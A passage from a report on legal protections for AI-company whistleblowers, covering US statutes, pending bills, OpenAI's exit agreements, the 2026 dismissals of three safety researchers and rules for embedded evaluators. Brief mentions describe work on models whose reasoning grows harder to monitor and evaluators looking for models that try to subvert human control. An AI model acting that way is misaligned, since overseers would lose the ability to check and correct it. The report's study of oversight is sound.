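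Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, alleged that the company had dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. The SEC's rules had defined the term more broadly, but the Court held that the statute's definition was clear.

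The ruling is awkward for companies as well as employees. A company that wants to hear about a problem before the SEC does has to ask its staff to use a channel that, by itself, gives them no protection under Dodd-Frank. An employee can get that protection by reporting to the SEC before telling the company, or at the same time.

### What changes when an AI company goes public

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, does protect purely internal reports. It applies to companies with publicly traded shares and others that must file regular reports with the SEC, so it already covers Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Staff at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic gain this protection once their company must file those reports, which happens some time after it first announces plans to sell shares to the public.

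Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee can report to a supervisor, a federal agency, or a member or committee of Congress. This removes the doubt about Congress under SB 53. Luskin notes that the remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and special damages. An employee normally has 180 days from the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor, so someone who spends a year trying to settle matters with the company may lose the claim. The Supreme Court has also held that the act can protect employees of a listed company's contractors.

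But the employee must reasonably believe that the company violated an SEC rule or committed one of several kinds of fraud, such as fraud against shareholders. A skipped safety test isn't fraud by itself, but a listed company makes many more formal statements to investors than a private one, including statements about its business risks. If its annual report described a testing programme that the company had abandoned, an engineer who reported the discrepancy would have a much better claim than one who reported only that the model was unsafe.

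Another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against deceptive business practices, including false claims to consumers. A company that falsely advertised a chatbot as safety-tested might be deceiving its customers even if it had no outside investors. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 9 October, to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the FTC's jurisdiction. Until Congress passes something like it, an employee who reports consumer deception to the FTC needs to find protection in another law.

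An employee who reports a company for deceiving investors or consumers has to show more than a broken promise. A company that sincerely promises a test in January and cancels it in June has not necessarily deceived anyone. The case is much stronger if the company never intended to run the test, or if it said in July that it had run it.

### Where the federal bills stand

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill most of the federal gap, but Congress has not passed it. Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Later, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

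The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former AI employees who report security weaknesses, violations of law, or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal proposals. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief, and the bill would protect both internal and external reports and stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have never taken "substantial and specific" danger to mean a catastrophe.

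In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of becoming law. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended protection to contractors, though Luskin reads the original bill as already covering independent contractors.

On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill that negotiators had agreed. Its announcement doesn't mention AI whistleblowers. The committee says the bill is based on the version it approved on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July, so an amendment in neither version would be in the bill only if the negotiators had added it. Employees can rely on the protection only if it is in the text that the president signs.

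The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft for public comment on 4 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July, House members introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits and transparency reports for AI developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

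The draft could also weaken protection in California. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and SB 53 stops applying wherever federal law overrides it. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive, because it covers every industry. But if SB 53 no longer required companies to follow their frameworks, employees could no longer report a failure to do so as a violation of SB 53. The overall effect on employees would depend on the federal protections that came with the change.

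Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may still move faster than Congress. Grassley's bill is relatively well placed for a second attempt because half of its original sponsors were Democrats.

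### Should a broken promise be enough?

In early 2025, a group of experts advising California's governor published draft recommendations on AI. The draft appeared to suggest protecting employees who report risky but legal conduct when that conduct violates company policy. Bullock and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but were giving their own opinions, advised strongly against this. They argued that if employees were protected only when a company broke its own policy, companies would have a reason not to adopt strong policies, because stronger policies would expose them to more whistleblowing.

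They recommended asking how serious and how likely the danger is. An employee at a company with no safety framework could then report the same hazard as an employee at a company with a detailed one.

Some whistleblower advocates want the law to also cover breaches of companies' public commitments on safety. An employee can often tell whether a test took place but not how dangerous the model is, which the test was meant to determine. Someone at xAI, for example, could have seen that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the company's published limit for dishonesty, but it would have been much harder to show that the model posed a substantial and specific danger to the public.

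These positions are closer than they look, because Bullock and Arnold were objecting to a rule that protects only employees who report a broken policy. A law could protect employees who report either a serious danger or a broken public commitment. It would then cover reports of danger even at a company with no policies.

Part of Bullock and Arnold's objection remains, because each specific promise would still give employees one more thing to report. Companies might respond by making vaguer promises, which they already have other reasons to do. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but it sets few minimum standards for the framework's contents. Anthropic's framework for SB 53 is thin, as Bullock and Arnold's argument would predict.

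The best compromise is probably to protect reports about published safety commitments without fining companies for every breach. A company that finished its evaluations three days late, as Anthropic once did, would not be fined, but it could not fire the employee who pointed out the delay. This would give companies less reason to weaken their promises than SB 53 does. The rule could exclude ordinary internal policies, since the public has never relied on them.

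### One skipped test and three reporters

Suppose the company in the Heron example is a large, unlisted developer in California. The framework it published under SB 53 requires a bioweapons test before every release, but the company releases Heron without running the test. Three people find out and tell the state's attorney general.

**The safety researcher** normally runs this test and knows that nobody ran it. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and both SB 53 and the general law protect her because she reasonably believes that the company broke its framework. She would be unwise to rest her report on the danger alone, because a missing test doesn't show that Heron can help anyone build a weapon. She might therefore struggle to show reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk.

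**The engineer outside the safety team** maintains the software that managers use to approve releases, and he sees that the field for the test result is empty. He is probably not a covered employee, but the general law protects him if he reports a violation. He would be reporting a violation of SB 53 if he wrote, "The company released Heron without the test that its framework requires." If he wrote "I think Heron is dangerous" instead, he might not be protected, because that doesn't describe a violation.

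The contractor who wrote the test questions learns that the company never used them. SB 53 doesn't protect her, and neither does the general law if she is really self-employed. In that case, the company could end her contract immediately. The Institute suggests that a long-term, full-time contractor for one company might persuade a court that she is effectively an employee. If a staffing agency employs her and dismisses her, she may have a claim against the agency, but that won't restore her work at the AI company. She could still give the attorney general confidential details of the violation under the federal trade-secret immunity.

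But if the company promised the test only in a blog post, skipping it would not break any duty under SB 53 unless the company also claimed to have run it. The table compares the three reporters under each law, assuming each works where that law applies.

| Law and situation | Safety researcher | Engineer outside the safety team | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, test required by the legal framework | Protected | Protected | Not protected, unless a court finds that she is an employee |
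| California, test promised only in a blog post | Only with reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York, test promised only in a blog post | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher, if she is an individual contractor |
| EU, test required by the AI Act | Protected | Protected | Protected |
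| Dodd-Frank | Only if she reports a suspected securities violation to the SEC | Same as the researcher | Uncertain |
| Defence-bill amendment, if enacted | Protected if she reasonably believes the company ignored a substantial danger | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |

A new federal law would help the contractor most. It would also help the engineer, who could then report a danger without first finding a broken rule. Until such a law passes, each of them should ask a lawyer before contacting an authority which law the skipped test may have broken, and whether that law protects someone in their position who reports to that authority.

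## Confidentiality rules, the press and dismissals

An employee who talks to a journalist or an outside researcher usually can't rely on whistleblower law, because American statutes mostly protect reports to managers and authorities. Otherwise, employees depend on what their contracts allow and whether the company chooses to enforce them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

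The EU directive's limited protection for people who go to the press is one exception. Another is American labour law, which protects many employees who speak out with their colleagues about pay or working conditions, though a skipped safety test usually doesn't count as either.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. *Vox* reported that anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned as pay.

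Companies often pay departing staff extra to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI instead threatened to take away equity its staff had already earned. Its documents allowed it to cancel vested equity and to exclude people from the equity sales it organised. Because the company was private, staff could normally sell only in those sales, so someone who refused to sign might keep their equity but be unable to sell it.

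Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement terms. *The New York Times* put the equity he stood to lose at about $1.7 million, and he said it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After *Vox* published its story, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and should never have had a provision allowing it to. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) described this as a backtrack. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

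Since May 2024, former OpenAI employees have been free to call the company reckless, but OpenAI did not release them from their duty of confidentiality, and they could still be sued for revealing an unpublished test result that supports the charge. OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but the threat of taking it can be enough to keep people quiet. Outsiders couldn't count the people who had kept quiet, because the agreement forbade them to mention it.

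In July 2024 it became public that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting to the SEC and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Such terms would be a more serious legal problem than a ban on criticism, because an SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

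Five senators then asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped employees from warning regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. OpenAI answered that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. It now states publicly that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and the California attorney general. The company's position on reports to authorities is much clearer than in early 2024, but its position on talking to outside researchers was still in dispute in late 2026.

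### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, one of two outside AI safety organisations that OpenAI had let examine its records. The other was Redwood Research.

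Korbak and Balesni also worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring software can check it for signs of deception. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that this was becoming harder and that Korbak had been investigating why this had happened with Astra-class models. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit not to build models that nobody can monitor. Wang, a programme manager, co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and a July petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees popularised the term.

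On 1 September *The Information* published an article about a technique behind Astra that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked details of the design and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays the *Journal*'s reporting. That month the company's security team reportedly called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

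Some of those chats were reportedly with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and used a setting that deletes messages automatically. OpenAI suspected the three of giving him details of its model designs. The setting alone is weak evidence that they did, because some people use it to hide things but others turn it on for all their chats as a precaution. It also makes the truth harder to establish, since the deleted messages might have incriminated or cleared the researchers.

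California generally forbids employers to ask for access to employees' personal messages. But section 980 of its Labor Code allows a company to request messages it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee who gets such a request would be wise to ask for it in writing and call a lawyer before unlocking the phone.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI first said that the three dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. The company told Huo that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond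 their work with an outside evaluator.

OpenAI also denied punishing anyone for their views. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with Huo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a post in which the company described its investigation as "thorough", but OpenAI has not published what any of the three disclosed, or to whom. It may have a good reason, since the details could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect.

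The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- **Korbak** says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says he heard this only orally and received no details, and that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to the letter, he coordinated his work with board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
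- **Wang** says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. An executive had given her access for recruiting, she says, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The letter states that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking the Astra story. They argue they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, but people sometimes leak information in ways that hurt their own cause. The three also wrote that colleagues were passing around allegations about a board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

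The reasons they report do not include the suspicion about Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI could have had several grounds for each dismissal, as its reference to repeated violations suggests. It could also have chosen some of those grounds after deciding on the dismissals.

Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing three people for doing so. Two days before the dismissals, the company had signed the White House accord, which requires an external auditor or evaluator. But a company can consistently invite evaluators in and still punish an unauthorised disclosure, so whether OpenAI contradicted itself depends on whether the three shared information it had agreed to share.

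On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what each had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal. According to Constantin, they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise that it would not do so. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

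By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a reply, and there was no public sign that the researchers had sued. The California attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, but Nolan says that inquiry concerned cybersecurity. A letter from members of Congress doesn't oblige a company to answer. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) had already complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter left out the logs he had requested. But House committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control the committees from January.

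### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Neither account can be confirmed from public information. OpenAI has most of the records that could help, though METR and Greenblatt may have copies of what they received.

| Question | Where to look | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did they tell outsiders? | Messages and files that METR and Greenblatt still have | Design details that nobody had cleared for release | Only public or approved material |
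| What were the rules? | Dated policies, training records, the agreement with METR | A clear rule that the three knew about | No clear rule, or one that OpenAI wrote afterwards |
| Who approved the contacts? | Emails with managers, executives and board members | No approval, or approval based on a false description | Approval of the contacts in question |
| What happened with the executive's email? | IT requests and mailbox logs | Wang opened several sensitive emails | Wang opened one and reported it at once |
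| How did OpenAI treat other staff? | Earlier cases of similar conduct | Dismissals of people who had raised no safety concerns | Only warnings |
| Why did managers choose dismissal? | The investigation file and the managers' messages | Discussion of security alone | Complaints about the researchers' safety work |

The rules in force at the time may be the hardest part to reconstruct. Korbak and colleagues describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and write that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. Someone who kept following August's practice in September could have broken a new rule without noticing.

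OpenAI and the researchers could also both be partly right. An employee may break a confidentiality rule, and the company may enforce it more harshly because it dislikes the employee's criticism. So an investigator would need the last two rows of the table even if the messages showed a violation.

### Why the companies want strict secrecy

Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets, unlike its model weights, can be passed on in a conversation. One engineer can tell another in five minutes that a certain design worked and several others failed, which could save a competitor months of experiments. Nolan cites a *Bloomberg* report that at least some of the information at issue in the dismissals concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such information would also be useful to someone planning an attack.

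The arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room gives the company a recent reason to worry about insiders. The Free Press Journal places the arrest before the three dismissals, but AsiaOne dates it to October, so it may have come too late to influence the phone checks in September. No published account connects the engineer to the researchers, but the case helps explain why a security team might not take a trusted employee's word about private messages.

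Letting employees choose which outsiders to trust also creates a problem. A law that protected disclosures to "safety organisations" would have to define them, and a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could set up an organisation that met the definition. Even an honest researcher may later take a job with a rival. An authority, by contrast, usually has legal duties to protect what it receives, and its staff can face penalties for leaking it. This is probably the best argument for Bullock's view that the law should not, in general, protect disclosures to outsiders of an employee's choosing.

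But a company can often keep a design secret while disclosing its effect on safety. The public doesn't need to know how Astra works to know that its reasoning is harder to monitor. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI acknowledged this in its paper on the model. If companies routinely published such effects, employees would have less reason to discuss them with outsiders, and a company that found a leak could more convincingly claim to be protecting a design.

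A very broad definition of confidential information also makes enforcement less predictable. If nearly everything is secret, staff who work with outsiders will routinely break the rule, and managers can choose whom to punish. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy offers mostly internal channels, so an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators needs separate guidance on what they may say.

### Agreed rules for talking to evaluators

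The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It included protocols on secure working space, disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and discussions with employees.

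Each organisation has a different task:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It will set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with the company.
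- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of on-site work reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

Apollo's terms show how an agreement can protect both interests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes a further rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell the assessors unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may make the refusal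 public and explain how it limits the findings.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for three days during a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report it without relying on the engineer. If the records are missing or Apollo can't access them, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might refuse because the claim is false, or because it is true and embarrassing. Readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

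This rule keeps rumours out of published reports and spares the engineer from being quoted. But it is weakest when no record exists, which is when employee testimony is most useful. A company could also use the attestation it was asked to give to guess who had spoken.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but considers it a retreat from Altman's September promise of access similar to an employee's. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Even so, written terms that outsiders can criticise are better than the uncertainty Korbak and Balesni say they worked under.

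The terms that Apollo and OpenAI have described mostly concern what an assessor may publish. Employees also need to know what they may say without risking their jobs. A workable set of rules for staff could include the following:

1. **Name the people and the channel.** Staff would talk to listed evaluators through an account that stores messages for a fixed period. This would rule out disappearing messages and give both sides a record.
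2. **Sort the subjects in advance.** Employees could freely discuss test results, safeguards and incidents, but would need clearance for model designs and code.
3. **Answer clearance requests quickly.** A named person would reply in writing within, say, two working days.
4. **Treat honest mistakes as mistakes.** Someone who disclosed too much and reported it promptly would get a correction or a warning. Dismissal would be for deliberate or repeated violations.
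5. **Offer a way around management.** If a manager refused clearance for a safety concern, the employee could ask a board committee to pass it to the evaluator.

Rules like these would have answered many of the questions about Korbak and Balesni, though not the one about Wang's access to an executive's email. They would also give the company a stronger case against someone who broke them. The White House accord's auditors are due by the end of the year, so the companies will soon have to settle these questions for their own staff. Putting the promise in the employment contract would protect employees further, since a company can easily change a policy.

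### Resigning in public or briefing in private

An employee who wants the public to know about a problem can resign and speak openly, or stay and talk to a journalist anonymously. Someone who resigns gives up a salary and often a career at the company, which makes their concern seem more sincere. The public also knows who is speaking, and lawmakers can question that person.

An Anthropic researcher resigned and issued warnings in September 2026. Huo reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to the resignation and that the warnings drew attention from people outside AI, including lawmakers. The researcher later testified. A single anonymous quotation in a newspaper would probably not have had that effect.

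A person who resigns loses access to the company's records, and their knowledge can soon be out of date. They are also still bound by confidentiality, so they may have to leave out the facts that would prove their point. This matters less when the dispute is about a public decision. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that an OpenAI researcher resigned in early 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and wrote in *The New York Times* that it could lead to manipulation of users. Readers already knew about the advertising, so they could judge the argument themselves.

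Anonymous sources can supply newer and more specific facts because they are still at the company. The press reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings about monitoring, and Congress later asked about it. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous source saw the events or has a grudge, and the company can't easily answer a charge when it doesn't know the details.

Employees who speak to the press anonymously can also be identified. California's shield law protects journalists who refuse to name a source, but it doesn't stop an employer from finding the source by other means and dismissing them. The search can also hurt employees who leaked nothing. The three OpenAI researchers say they don't know who leaked the Astra story, yet the investigation that followed reportedly led security staff to their phones. If they are telling the truth, all three lost their jobs despite having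 nothing to do with the leak, and the leaker remained employed.

The choice should depend partly on what the person has to say. An employee who disagrees with the company's direction loses little by resigning before speaking out, because they don't need documents to make that argument. If an employee has seen that a required test never ran, they should generally go to an authority before speaking to a journalist, for legal protection and because an authority can demand the test log.

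### General warnings and specific allegations

A warning that a company is reckless may be correct without being evidence that the company broke a commitment. When OpenAI employees went public in June 2024, Platformer ran an article titled *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Their warnings were vague partly because of their confidentiality agreements, and partly because some of their concerns were about future accidents, which could not yet be documented.

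Kokotajlo made at least one allegation that others could check. He told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before getting approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using the model there, then looked again and confirmed that it had. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan raised the matter in a letter to Altman.

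Microsoft could check this allegation just by searching its own records, because it named a model, a place and a missing approval. A claim that OpenAI and Microsoft didn't take safety seriously would be much harder to confirm or refute. Even so, testing without approval broke a public commitment only if one of the companies had publicly promised that the board would approve such tests. It may have broken only an internal procedure.

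The researchers' letter of October 2026 contains both kinds of claim. It warns that frontier models across the industry are becoming harder to monitor, without presenting this as proof that OpenAI had broken a rule, and it urges the company to keep Altman's promise of "employee-like" access for evaluators. That promise has since become easier to check, because anyone can compare the access OpenAI gives its employees with the access it gives Apollo or METR. The main obstacle is that "employee-like" was never defined.

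General warnings can still be useful. A legislator deciding whether to require audits may want to know that experienced staff are frightened, even if they can't name a violation. But general warnings, even many of them, don't prove that a company broke a commitment.

### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues for retaliation under California's AI safety law, California's general whistleblower law or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has to show four things:

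1. The employee made a report that the law protects.
2. The employer knew or suspected it.
3. The employer then harmed the employee, for example by dismissing them.
4. The report was a contributing factor in that decision, even if it wasn't the main one.

If the employee succeeds, the employer can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the report. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher bar than the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

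The US Supreme Court applied this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* in 2024. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his work was independent. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him in 2012 and said it was cutting jobs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jury that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he didn't have to. An employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even if it does so without hostility.

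The ruling makes such cases easier to win, but they are still difficult. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors that the report only needed to have "tended to affect" the dismissal. The court held that the report must have actually contributed to it. Murray still had no final judgment thirteen years after losing his job.

Managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report, so employees usually rely on indirect evidence. Timing is often the easiest evidence to obtain. A dismissal one week after a report looks suspicious, but much less so if the company had begun investigating the employee for misconduct a month before the report. The company's explanation may also be doubtful if it changes, or if other employees did the same thing and kept their jobs.

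The stated reason for a dismissal can matter a great deal, as the case of a senior safety executive dismissed by OpenAI in January 2026 shows. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI dismissed her after she opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

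She would first have to show that her opposition was a protected report. Disagreeing with a planned product ordinarily isn't one, unless she reasonably believed that the release would break the law or had another ground that a statute recognises. It would also matter whether the colleague's complaint came before or after her objection to the product. The investigation file would show what evidence OpenAI had, and its records might show how it had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. She would lose if OpenAI proved that it would have dismissed anyone for what it believed she had done, even if some executives were glad that she left.

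Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, has described more direct evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board and later dismissed him for leaking a document that he had sent to three outside researchers, which he says contained nothing sensitive. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had cited the memo as a reason for dismissing him rather than warning him. If OpenAI did say that, it would be strong evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. The company has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure.

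Korbak, Balesni and Wang would have difficulty with the first part of the test. They have said publicly that OpenAI punished them for their safety work or their contact with outsiders, but American law probably doesn't protect their conversations with METR or Greenblatt. Their claim would be stronger if they had also told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework and could show that the people who dismissed them knew they had done so. The timing would also be open to argument, because the dismissals came soon after their work on the Hugging Face investigation but also one month after the Astra leak, which gives OpenAI another explanation.

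Such disputes are easier to resolve if the employee put the concern in writing beforehand. A short, dated message should name the commitment or law at issue, describe what happened and go to someone with the authority to investigate. If the company later dismisses the employee without written reasons, as Korbak says OpenAI did, the employee can ask for them by email, because a written answer makes it harder for the company to change its explanation in court.

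## How well insider reporting works in other industries

AI companies' disputes with their staff are too few and recent for anyone to calculate how often insider reporting exposes a broken promise. Researchers have far more data on accounting fraud, fraud against the government and workplace safety. In those fields, employees expose a substantial minority of the serious wrongdoing that comes to light, and they report more when speaking up harms them less or earns them money.

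### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies became public. They began with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, excluded those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the exposure. They assigned credit strictly, naming the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* for Enron rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press calls the Enron whistleblower.

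In 152 of the cases, the fraud came to light by means other than the company's own governance. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these frauds, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each, auditors about 10 per cent, and the SEC about 7 per cent.

The 17 per cent is a share of exposed frauds, so it doesn't measure the chance that an employee will expose a particular fraud. Frauds that nobody discovered are missing from the data, and so are those that a company stopped early after an internal report. The figure may also be too low, because a fraud that an employee secretly revealed to a journalist would have counted as the journalist's discovery.

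Financial rewards made a large difference. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in all other industries. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who sues over fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that neither strict regulation nor flatter hierarchies explained the difference. They found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation had increased the share of frauds that employees exposed, although their data ended only two years after Congress passed the act.

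### Rewards and company behaviour

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests whether rewards attract weak claims and tempt employees to bypass their own company, as critics expect. It examines more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals courts made such lawsuits more lucrative in their own regions at different times, so the paper could compare the courts there with courts elsewhere.

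Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits where the incentives rose. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5 per cent longer. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3 per cent, as did the share that ended in a settlement. Both shares should have fallen if the extra lawsuits had mostly been worthless. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have told their employer first.

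Rewards also seem to deter some fraud. Lee, an accounting researcher, found that exposure to state reward laws reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent, according to Chicago Booth. The SEC's reward programme, which began in 2011, had a similar effect.

Allegations can change a company's behaviour even without a reward for the whistleblower. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* found that accused companies misreported their finances less than similar companies did, and became less aggressive about avoiding tax. The improvement lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. The sample consisted of 317 public companies accused between 2003 and 2010. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out that it left out whistleblowers who had not filed a retaliation claim with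 the government, so the result may not apply to disputes without such a claim.

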